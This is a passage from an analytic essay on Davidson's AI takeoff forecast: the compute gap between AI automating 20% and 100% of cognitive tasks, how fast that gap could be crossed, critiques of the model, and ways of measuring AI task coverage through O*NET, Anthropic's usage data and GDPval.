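Davidson's estimate of the gap also depends on the total compute that AGI needs. If AGI takes only 10³⁰ FLOP, there is little room between the AI of 2022 and AGI, and his estimate falls to 2 or 3. If it takes 10³⁸ or more, he finds the arguments from horizon length and differences between tasks more convincing, and his estimate rises to 5 or 6. When he ran his model many times with randomly drawn inputs, the median gap was only about 3.3, because low training requirements ruled out wide gaps.

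### Whether to average lower bounds

The reviewer's objection to averaging lower bounds applies to several of these rows. For example, the IQ calculation leaves out everything that is harder for machines than for people, so it is not evidence that the gap is close to 2. The reviewer would instead take roughly the largest bound, which is more than 5 if one trusts horizon length and more than 4 otherwise.

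Some of these distances might add up. If tasks that need reinforcement learning span 4 orders of magnitude of training, as language tasks seem to, and each also needs 4 orders of magnitude more training than a comparable language task, then the hardest reinforcement learning task needs 8 orders of magnitude more than the easiest language task. This matters only if people earn money doing both.

Davidson makes the mistake about bounds that the reviewer describes. He writes that a gap much above 5 seems "in tension with" the way IQ rises with brain size, but that evidence gives only a lower bound of 2, which is consistent with a gap of 6 or 10.

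But the largest of these bounds is likely to be too high, because it is the highest of several rough guesses. If five people independently estimate the same quantity, each with a typical error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.7 orders of magnitude too high.

A reasonable compromise is to drop the brain comparisons, which hardly constrain the answer, and average the three remaining rows, which are all about 5. The difficulty of partial automation would then lower the figure by an amount nobody has measured. An estimate of 4 is therefore still defensible, though for a different reason from the one Davidson's average suggests.

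*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* describes a similar dispute over Cotra's report. It says Cotra collected some plausible estimates and averaged them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such forecasts, rejected this approach, and the post sides with him. Averaging helps when the errors are independent and fall on both sides of the truth, but Cotra's anchors all relied on the same comparison between brains and computers, and Davidson's brain comparisons all leave out the same thing.

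### What later models assume

Later economic models have kept Davidson's basic idea and changed the numbers. The most detailed is *GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI of how AI and the world economy might develop together. It needs a rule for turning effective compute into a share of tasks, and uses a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log S) ÷ (log T − log S)

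Here C is the effective compute of the best AI, S is the level at which new automation starts, and T is the level at which AI can do everything. The share is 10 percent when C is below S and 100 percent when C is above T. Between S and T, every tenfold increase in C adds the same number of percentage points.

GATE's starting figure of 10 percent is much higher than Davidson's figure of less than 1 percent because it includes what computers did before modern AI. Epoch AI inferred the 10 percent partly from the share of world output spent on computing. GATE also covers all labour and does not treat physical work separately.

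By default, T is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, a figure taken loosely from Cotra. To set S, Epoch AI supposed that another decade of growth at current rates, or 5 orders of magnitude, would bring substantial new automation. That puts S about 55 percent of the way back from T to the largest training run at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI took to be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (One heading in the paper says 52 percent.) Users can choose anything from 40 to 80 percent:

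| Distance from S to T, as a share of the distance from the largest run to T | New automation starts at | AI does 20% of tasks at | Gap from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10³²·² | 10³²·⁷ | 3.8 OOMs |
| 55% (default) | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10³¹·² | 5.3 OOMs |
| 80% | 10²⁷·⁹ | 10²⁸·⁸ | 7.7 OOMs |

GATE's default gap is more than one order of magnitude wider than Davidson's, and his estimate of 4 orders of magnitude is near the bottom of GATE's range. Epoch AI cites Davidson among its sources and says it has only weak evidence for GATE's default, so the difference isn't independent evidence.

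Part of the difference may also come from mismatched units. Cotra's figure is for 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures compute by the algorithms of early 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Cotra's figure should shrink by about 2 orders of magnitude in GATE's units. The same 55 percent would then put the gap between 20 and 100 percent at about 4.2 orders of magnitude, very close to Davidson's.

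Unlike Davidson's default settings, GATE lets developers make up for a smaller training run with more running compute. Adding 2 orders of magnitude of running compute replaces 1 of training compute, up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. This lowers both thresholds equally, so the gap between them stays the same.

Even with that help, the default settings imply little new automation so far. A training run with 120 times GPT-4's compute, about the most one large data centre could do in three months in late 2026, would bring the share of tasks automated to only about 14 percent. Such a small advance on the computers of 2000 is hard to reconcile with models that can finish a week's worth of programming, unless software work is a very small share of all tasks or the default thresholds are too high.

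The model also uses a straight line for convenience. Epoch AI says any other curve would work, and the toy example with 100 subtasks would produce one that is nearly flat for most of its length and then almost vertical.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks take 7 orders of magnitude more compute to run than cognitive ones. This figure can't replace Davidson's, which concerns training and excludes physical work. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, Kokotajlo kept the structure of Cotra's model but replaced her compute requirements with his own.

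*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) ties the automated share of tasks to AI's time horizon. It draws on the idea that a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work a task contains. A model that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would then complete about 93 percent of 4-hour ones, and it could reliably do tasks up to a certain length but not longer ones. An advantage of using time horizons is that METR measures them, whereas nobody can measure the compute needed for AI that doesn't exist. But this approach treats length as the only thing that determines whether AI can do a task, which doesn't fit AI's poor results on some work that needs judgement.

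## How long the gap from 20 to 100 percent would take to cross

How long a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes to cross depends on how fast effective compute grows. At a steady pace:

years to cross = size of the gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs added each year

The effective compute in the largest training run is the money spent on it, times the FLOP each dollar buys, times the efficiency of the algorithms. In OOMs, the growth rates therefore add up:

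growth in effective compute = growth in spending + growth in hardware efficiency + growth in algorithmic efficiency

### The simple case

Davidson first estimates how long crossing the gap would take with growth from human investment alone, roughly as if companies built better and better AI but used it only for demonstrations. He splits spending in two because a company can quickly claim a larger share of the world's AI chips, but only up to a point.

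| Source of growth | Assumed pace | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run's share of the world's AI computing | Doubles every year until it reaches a cap | 0.3, then 0 |
| World spending on AI computing | Doubles about every 3 years | 0.1 |
| Computation per dollar | Doubles about every 3 years at first | 0.1, rising |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles about every 2.2 years | 0.14 |

(Davidson's text has the share tripling every year. But he also gives its growth rate as 72 percent, which compounds continuously to a doubling, and a doubling fits his total better.)

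The total starts at about 0.7 OOMs a year and drops to about 0.4 once the share of chips reaches its cap. Davidson's average over the whole gap is about 0.5, so 4 OOMs take 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. A gap of 2 OOMs would take only two or three years, because the rising share of chips would cover half of it.

### How AI speeds up its own development

Davidson's main forecast comes from a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. It includes some delays that the simple sum leaves out, and these stretch the 8 years to about 12. It then lets AI help with research, which cuts the 12 years to about 5. The simulation repeats the same steps over and over:

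1. It calculates the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. A curve converts this into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI reaches 20 percent at 10³² 2020-FLOP and 100 percent at 10³⁶.
3. AI takes over that share of tasks in the economy and a larger share in hardware and software research, which Davidson assumes is somewhat easier to automate. When AI can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks, it might already do 40 percent of research tasks.
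4. Research speeds up, so chips and algorithms improve faster. The economy also grows faster, which leaves more money for training.
5. The next round therefore starts with more effective compute, and AI can take over more tasks.

Another assumption in the model is that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate 6 percent of tasks, and then spend much more on chips and research.

The size of the boost in step 4 depends on how much of the research AI does. If AI does a share x of the tasks at least as productively as people did, researchers can put all their time into the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). If AI does much more work on its share of the tasks than people did, output rises further, but the tasks left to people limit the increase. Davidson's best guess for the maximum is 1/(1 − x)³. AI that does 20 percent of research tasks would therefore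 multiply research output by 1.25 to 2, and AI that does 75 percent would multiply it by 4 to 64.

Most of the acceleration therefore comes late. In Davidson's simulations, the median time for algorithms to double in efficiency is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about ten weeks when it is one year away. The acceleration has limits in the model because, however many AI researchers there are, hardware research still needs laboratories and machines, and software research needs computing power for experiments.

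The best-guess inputs are very uncertain, so Epoch AI, which programmed the model, ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from Davidson's ranges. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a public version in which anyone can change the inputs.

| Years from 20 to 100 percent | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
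| Simulations with AGI at about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own view | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The simulated median is shorter than 5 years partly because the typical gap in the simulations is narrower, at 3.3 OOMs. The simulations also allow for the possibility that research is much easier to automate than other work. Simulations that cross the gap in under a year are mostly ones where the gap is small and the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so a company can cross most of the gap just by buying more chips.

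Davidson adjusted these results by eye. He gave more weight to a crossing that takes less than a year, in case AI improves in a sudden jump, but he thought that gathering data and putting AI to work would generally take longer than in the model. The two changes nearly cancel out at the median but widen the range on both sides.

### Why a smaller gap can delay AGI

A narrower gap takes less time to cross, but it can also make AGI arrive later. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP whatever the size of the gap. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI can do a fifth of cognitive work at 10³² FLOP and then helps with research the rest of the way. If the gap is one order of magnitude, AI can't do a fifth of cognitive work until 10³⁵ FLOP, so people have to get from 10³² to 10³⁵ largely by themselves.

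This effect is stronger because the model's code spaces all the thresholds in proportion to the gap, including those for easier tasks, below 20 percent. If AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is 4 OOMs, AI can do 5 percent of tasks at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. If the gap is 1 OOM, it needs about 10³⁴·⁶ FLOP, so the investment boom also comes much later.

The model's spacing rule can give odd results. If someone assumes that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the 20 percent threshold alone, the investment boom comes about two and a half years earlier, although nothing about the easy tasks has changed. The general point still seems right, since AI that is useful earlier can help earlier, but the number of years depends on an arbitrary rule.

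### Kannegieter's case for a longer wait

Trent Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's forecast in late 2023. He accepted the feedback loop but gave five reasons to expect full automation later than Davidson did. Davidson encouraged him to publish the review and replied to most of it.

Kannegieter's first concern was data. The internet was filling up with AI-written text, and a model trained on such text can lose rare but important patterns. Lawsuits and publishers might also prevent developers from training on good human writing. Davidson agreed that data mattered but thought AI-generated training data might eventually be better than random internet text. So far Davidson looks closer to the truth. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho attributes much of the recent gain in efficiency to better data, some of it synthetic.

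The second argument was that more compute wouldn't give the models of 2020 common sense. Kannegieter cited tests of abstract reasoning on which people scored 91 percent and GPT-4 scored 33 percent, and he doubted that companies would trust such systems with work where one mistake could be catastrophic. Davidson replied that abstraction may come with scale, but conceded that full automation might need new ideas, for instance about memory, and that waiting for them "could delay things significantly". Reasoning models, arguably one such idea, arrived within a year, and progress sped up.

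Kannegieter also thought that Davidson overstated how much automation would add to output. A bank might pay a trader $100,000 a year to bring in $150,000. A program that brings in $140,000 and costs almost nothing is worse at the job but far more profitable, so the bank would switch and total output would fall slightly. This violates the 1/(1 − x) formula's assumption that AI at least matches the people it replaces. Davidson called his own assumptions about GDP "aggressive and unrealistic". But he doubted that this mattered much unless slow adoption also delays the investment boom, because the share of GDP that people invest in AI has more effect than the size of GDP.

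The most technical dispute is about how well research divides among many workers. Davidson's model raises the amount of research effort to the power of 0.7, so ten times the effort gives about five times the progress. Kannegieter pointed to a study of machine learning by Tamay Besiroglu that suggests a power between 0.02 and 0.13. At 0.1, ten times the effort gives only 1.26 times the progress. With Davidson's other inputs unchanged, this moves the model's date for full automation from 2040 to 2045.

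Davidson answered that such studies make the penalty look too large for AI. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and the average recruit gets worse, but neither happens when a company runs more copies of the same AI. A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed, which avoids having to divide the work. He conceded that his penalty might still be too small. More recent work tends to support Kannegieter on this point. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of AI researchers.

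Kannegieter's last argument was that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, could set AI back by about 20 months. An invasion would postpone AGI whenever it happened, but would lengthen the crossing from 20 to 100 percent only if it happened during the crossing. The same is true of a shortage of data or a missing idea.

### How fast effective compute grows now

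Effective compute has grown much faster than Davidson expected. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold (0.7 OOMs) a year since 2020. Higher spending accounts for about 0.54 OOMs of this and better value from chips for about 0.17. Training compute alone has grown as fast as effective compute grows from all sources at the start of Davidson's simple case, which leaves out any help from AI.

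Algorithmic progress is much harder to estimate. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold each year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a gain of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025 by measuring how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model fell.

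Ho's best guess is that effective compute grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, crossing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take 2.4 years, before counting any further acceleration from AI. If algorithms only triple in efficiency each year, it would take 3.4 years.

These calculations treat compute and algorithms as independent, which they probably aren't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs grow, such as the switch to transformers. If training runs stopped growing, much of the measured progress in algorithms might stop too.

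Compute growth may also slow soon. About a third of it has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the top companies have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can't take much more, their growth will depend on chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOMs. If training compute slowed to that rate, the crossing would take 2.9 years if algorithms improved tenfold a year and 4.6 years if they improved threefold. Davidson's model includes the same kind of slowdown, though he expected compute to be growing more slowly when it began.

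### Whether the crossing has begun

Davidson thought that 10²⁷ 2020-FLOP would be too little for AI to do 20 percent of cognitive work. He estimated from market values that the threshold was above 3 × 10²⁸, and his best guess was 10³². Comparing these figures with the AI of 2026 requires converting today's training runs into 2020-FLOP.

The largest training run with a listed Epoch AI estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models have probably passed it. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. The table adjusts a run of that size for algorithmic progress from mid-2020 to late 2026, at four different rates. The last column applies the curve in Davidson's model.

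| Yearly gain in efficiency | Run in 2020-FLOP | Tasks AI can do, by Davidson's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 × 10²⁹ | None |
| 3 times | 2 × 10³⁰ | About 2% |
| 6 times | 1.5 × 10³² | Just over 20% |
| 10 times | 4 × 10³³ | Nearly 50% |

The largest training runs have passed both of Davidson's lower figures at all four rates of algorithmic progress. Whether they have passed his best guess depends almost entirely on how fast algorithms have improved, so we can't tell from compute whether AI has reached 20 percent. If Davidson is right about AGI, algorithms can't have improved fiftyfold a year since 2020, the top of Ho's range, because today's models would then be well beyond AGI. Even the tenfold rate looks too high for the whole period. Ho suspects that progress may have sped up only in recent years.

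### Newer forecasts

*Takeoff speeds update* reran Davidson's model with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. At that pace, growth of four orders of magnitude takes a little under four years without help from AI. The update also replaced the model's starting point with a guess that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Adding Davidson's estimates of the remaining distance put full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

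Together the changes moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to about 2030, with a range from 2026 in the aggressive scenario to 2035 in the conservative one. In the central scenario, AI automates at least 20 percent of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and half of them by the end of 2027. AI seems to have started speeding up work at AI companies. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very large pieces of work on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

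The AI Futures Model extends the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding. *Reevaluating AI 2027* gives the model's default assumption as a doubling every 4 months, which was faster than the 135 to 175 days in the trends available early in 2026. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is faster still. A hypothetical gap from a horizon of one working day to one working year is eight doublings, which would take 2.7 years at 4 months per doubling and 3.8 years at 175 days. Both are close to Davidson's median, but extending the gap to a horizon of a decade would add more than a year to either figure.

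## Measuring coverage by task lists and by use

Researchers can check whether AI has reached the lower end of Davidson's gap by listing the tasks people do at work and finding out which of them AI can do. This is more direct than measuring compute, which can't answer the question. Economists usually take the list from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and score the tasks either by judging where AI could help or by looking at what people use it for.

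### From a task list to a percentage

O\*NET's *Task Statements* contains 18,838 tasks, each tied to one occupation. For example, one task of a data entry keyer is to find and correct errors in the data or report them to a supervisor. The database marks most tasks as "core" or "supplemental", and workers and experts in each occupation rate the tasks' importance and frequency.

To turn the list into a coverage figure, researchers give each task a score, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. Suppose an occupation has four core tasks and two supplemental ones, and core tasks count double. The weights add up to 10. If AI can do two of the core tasks and one supplemental task, it covers (2 + 2 + 1) ÷ 10, or 50 percent of the occupation. Researchers then average coverage across occupations, usually weighting each by its number of workers. To calculate Davidson's percentage, they would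 weight occupations by pay instead.

The weights within an occupation are a weak point, because the ratings show how often workers do a task but not how long it takes. Counting all core tasks equally can give odd results, as in one study that found barbers fairly exposed to AI, presumably because their paperwork counted as much as cutting hair.

### Judging what AI could speed up

That study was by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They defined a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. Each task went into one of three groups:

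- **Not exposed:** the model would save less than half the time or make the result worse.
- **Directly exposed:** ChatGPT or a similar tool would halve the time by itself.
- **Exposed with software:** the model would not be enough by itself, but someone could build software on top of it that would halve the time.

The human raters were the researchers and people who had already reviewed GPT models' output for OpenAI. GPT-4 also rated the tasks.

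| What counts as exposed | Share of tasks, human raters | Share of tasks, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 15% | 14% |
| Direct exposure, plus half credit for exposure with software | 31% | 35% |
| Both kinds in full | 47% | 56% |

When tasks that needed additional software were counted as half exposed, about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, so weighting workers by pay would probably raise these figures.

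Even the lowest figures, 14 and 15 percent, are close to Davidson's 20 percent threshold, yet his own estimate that year was below 1 percent. The gap is this wide mainly because a task can count as exposed when AI only speeds it up, even if a person still has to do part of it. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a contract in one hour instead of two still works for an hour. If all tasks took equally long, halving the time for 15 percent of them would free only 7.5 percent of working time.

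In practice the definition is a little closer to automation than it sounds. When Eloundou and colleagues checked their ratings, the tasks that met the definition were mostly ones where AI could do the core of the work or nearly all of it. But they relied on judgement and did not have a model carry out the tasks. Much of the software they had in mind did not exist yet, and they did not forecast when anyone would build or adopt it.

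The ratings of individual tasks are also shaky. People and GPT-4 each rated about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed, but they agreed much less on which tasks those were. Their ratings of direct exposure matched on 81 percent of tasks, when about 75 percent would have matched by chance because both put so few tasks in that group.

One problem was that the raters knew more about language models than about other occupations. For much of the work, they rated general activities, mostly without seeing the occupations they belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter and an online merchant who emails confirmations.

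Some other exposure indices compare task descriptions with the text of patents, and others link what AI can do to the abilities each occupation needs. To compare several measures of how automatable occupations are, Epoch AI converted them to a common scale that shows how far each occupation is from the average. Such a scale can show that accountants are more exposed than nurses, but not what share of either job AI can do.

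### Counting what people use AI for

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. The January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), covers a million conversations from the chat service Claude.ai and a million exchanges from Anthropic's API, which lets businesses build Claude into their own software. Claude classified the anonymised transcripts and matched them to O\*NET tasks. The most common task, correcting errors in software, made up 6 percent of the conversations and 10 percent of the API exchanges.

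Claude also sorts the conversations by how people work with it. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little discussion or only gives feedback as needed. It counts as augmentation if the user is learning about something, working through a task with Claude or asking for comments on finished work. In November 2025, 45 percent of Claude.ai conversations were automation and 52 percent were augmentation. On the API, about three quarters were automation.

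The share of automation has not risen steadily as the models improved, so a rise in it is not a reliable sign of better AI. On Claude.ai it rose from 41 percent in January 2025 to 49 percent in August, then fell to 45 percent in November. In *Learning curves*, the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found slightly more augmentation on Claude.ai in February 2026 and a sharp fall in automation on the API. People who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less than newer users, although more of their conversations succeeded. New product features and changes in who uses Claude can evidently change the share as much as better models can.

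The index's best-known figure is the share of jobs in which people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. It was 36 percent in the first report, which used data from January 2025. It had reached 49 percent by November 2025 and was still about 49 percent in February 2026. The main text of the June edition has no newer figure.

If Claude is in use for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs, it could cover anywhere from 12 to about 62 percent of all tasks, assuming that every job has the same number of tasks. The low figure assumes exactly a quarter of the tasks in those jobs and none elsewhere, and the high figure assumes every task in those jobs and nearly a quarter in all the others. The truth is probably nearer the lower end, since only about 4 percent of jobs had three quarters of their tasks in use when Anthropic first measured this. The 49 percent figure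 therefore does not mean that AI can do half of all jobs or half of all tasks.

The bar for "in use" is also very low. Anthropic leaves out tasks with fewer than 15 conversations to protect privacy but counts all the others, so 15 conversations in a million are enough. Because Anthropic pools the data from all its reports, a task that has counted once continues to count, and the figure can rise but not fall. The figure also doesn't measure improvement on tasks already included. Nearly all the tasks in February's data had appeared before, so the total barely moved even though Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime.

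### Use that fails

Attempts to use AI often fail, so Anthropic has Claude judge whether each conversation succeeded. In November 2025, the success rate was 67 percent on Claude.ai and 49 percent on the API. Anthropic checked this kind of judgement against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and describes it as right in direction but not exact.

With these success rates, Anthropic calculates what it calls effective AI coverage, the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully:

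effective coverage = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × success rate)

Tasks that don't appear in the data count as zero. Radiologists score much higher on this measure than on a plain count of tasks, because Claude does well at interpreting images and writing reports, which take up most of their time. Microbiologists score lower, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory research that takes longest. Anthropic also found that teachers and software developers were less affected on this measure than on a count of tasks.

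The success rates probably overstate what Claude could do in 2025. On the API, they fell to 50 percent for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours, and on Claude.ai the trend line would reach 50 percent at about 19 hours. METR's tests gave the main model in the sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a time horizon of only 2 hours. METR assigns models a fixed set of tasks, while users choose tasks they expect to work, and in a chat they can split a long task into steps and correct mistakes. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well Claude would do on the tasks people kept for themselves. Models have improved a great deal since November 2025, though, so they would probably do better on the same tasks today.

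### Combining judgement and use

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combine exposure ratings and usage data in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues judged that a language model could speed it up and if people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and assistance gets half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average across the tasks in each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

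Anthropic reports that Claude covers 33 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, although language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of it. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, have no coverage.

AI's current limits explain only part of the difference between what it could do in theory and what people use it for. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills and sending prescription details to pharmacies as fully exposed, yet Anthropic has not seen Claude do this. Observed exposure would be zero whether pharmacies needed special software, needed a person to check the result, or used another company's AI.

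The half weight for assistance makes the percentages hard to interpret, since a score of 30 percent could mean that Claude does 30 percent of the work by itself or helps with 60 percent. The measure also depends on judgements from 2023, so a task that the raters thought was beyond language models still scores zero, however well AI does it now. So far this matters little, as only 3 percent of Claude usage involves such tasks.

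In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. It asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, which is close to Davidson's question. Across occupations, the answers were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years' experience put the current share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. The more experienced people may have a better idea of what their jobs involve, or they may do harder work.

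The survey can't give a figure for the whole economy because it reached only people who already use Claude regularly. About 30 percent of them had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers. The usage data have the same bias, with computer tasks making up about a third of conversations on Claude.ai. Other companies' data could help correct this, but published comparisons are limited. Anthropic notes that both its results and Microsoft's show people in poorer countries using AI more for schoolwork and people in richer ones using it more for leisure. This doesn't show whether Microsoft's customers use AI for the same jobs as Claude's users.

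A conversation can also match a task in a job without AI having done any of that job's work. Tasks from education and libraries made up 15 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, mostly because students wanted help with coursework. A student revising for an exam may therefore add to the measured coverage of teaching without saving a teacher any time. Observed exposure partly avoids this problem by counting only use at work.

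### One job scored four ways

Data entry keyers type information from documents into computer systems. The table lists scores for their job by exposure, two measures of use and share of pay. The exposure figure is the average for office and administrative occupations.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Exposure: work that AI could in theory speed up | 90% |
| Tasks in use, counted equally (2 out of 9) | 22% |
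| Observed exposure, weighted by time | 67% |
| Share of pay for work that Claude completes successfully | about 45% |

The task count is low because most of the nine tasks are ones like storing documents and selecting materials. Observed exposure is three times as high because keyers spend most of their day reading documents and entering the data, work that people often hand over to Claude entirely.

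The share of pay is a rough estimate. Data entry keyers earn the same for every hour, so weighting their tasks by pay is the same as weighting them by time. Their observed exposure is 67 percent. If that is the share of work they could hand over, and Claude succeeds at 67 percent of it, the average on Claude.ai, then Claude covers about 45 percent of their pay (0.67 × 0.67). The real figure may be higher, because Anthropic describes Claude's success rate at data entry as high.

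Coverage could also be zero by Davidson's standard, which counts a task only if handing it to AI would be profitable. A firm may have no use for a system that enters a third of its invoices incorrectly, since checking every entry could cost as much as typing it. The same usage data are therefore consistent with coverage of either zero or two thirds, depending on how many errors a firm can tolerate.

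Whichever score is right, the job hardly affects Davidson's percentage. If keyers are one worker in a thousand and earn 60 percent of the average wage, they receive 0.06 percent of all pay, and automating 45 percent of their work would add less than 0.03 percentage points.

### What the task list misses

Davidson avoids scoring half-finished tasks by dividing work into its smallest pieces, but the tasks in O\*NET are much larger. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the example of computer and information research scientists, the closest occupation to an AI researcher. Their first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost everything they do. AI can do some of that but not all of it, so neither yes nor no is accurate. Epoch AI proposes more than 60 narrower tasks for AI research alone, each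 rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement).

Task lists may leave out some work. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that jobs can depend on skills nobody writes down, and that their analysis would largely fail if occupations don't break down into tasks. When people in Anthropic's survey named work that AI would never be able to do, they most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation. These tend to be part of how someone does every task rather than separate tasks.

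The list also changes slowly. O\*NET's *Data Entry Keyers* still describes entering data from cancelled cheques "onto tapes or disks". According to O\*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release updated the task ratings for 205 occupations and added emerging tasks for 49. At one such release a year, updating the 912 occupations for which workers and experts supply data would take more than four years. O\*NET's count of 923 occupations updated in 2025 includes changes to other information, such as job titles. An old list matters less for Davidson's percentage than for most uses, because the percentage gives no weight to tasks newer than 2020.

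Physical work causes a larger mismatch. Davidson's percentage covers only cognitive tasks, while all the figures above cover whole jobs, including the cooking and the motorcycle repairs. Leaving out physical work would raise those figures. A September 2026 technical report recommends adding remote work to the database's descriptions of working conditions, which would help to separate cognitive from physical work.

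### Whether anyone tracks Davidson's percentage

After hearing Davidson discuss his forecast on a podcast, a listener asked in an online forum whether anyone had estimated what percentage of tasks AI had reached, how that had changed and where it was heading. One reply pointed to Epoch AI's version of Davidson's model, which at its default settings put the share close to zero and projected that it would reach 1 percent around 2029. Another quoted Davidson's estimate of how much money automating 1 percent of tasks would be worth, but neither reply gave a measured percentage.

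There still seems to be no public tracker. The Anthropic Economic Index has a dashboard, but it tracks the use of Claude, and in mid-November 2026 its data had last been updated in June. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets people enter their own assumptions about AI and see what the economy of 2030 might look like. On the forecasting site Metaculus, casens (2021) invited predictions about key American professions from December 2020 onwards in *How much will the average degree of automation change*. The question closed in April 2025, and the site doesn't plan to settle it until the end of 2029.

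Most of the parts for a tracker exist. O\*NET has the tasks, the US government publishes wages for each occupation, and Anthropic has estimated how long workers spend on each task. The missing part is a test of whether AI can do each task to a professional standard after a firm has had a year to adapt. Raters' opinions and chat records can't show this, so somebody would have to give AI the work and check the results.

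## Measuring coverage by giving AI real work

Two large tests give AI real work, or something close to it, and have people compare the results with a professional's. In OpenAI's GDPval, AI creates the reports, spreadsheets and other files that office workers produce. In the Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, it carries out whole freelance projects. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional 85 percent of the time on GDPval and 6 percent of the time on the Remote Labor Index.

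### GDPval

To choose the work for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. In each sector, it looked for the five mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. An occupation counted as mainly digital if people do at least 60 percent of its O\*NET tasks on a computer. The 44 occupations selected range from lawyers and nurses to concierges, and their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

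People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work. The published scores come from 220 tasks, five for each occupation, which take a professional about seven hours on average.

Someone from the same occupation as the task reads the request and ranks the unlabelled results, which takes over an hour per task. In the first round, each model tried each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

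| Model | Reported | Wins or ties against the professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

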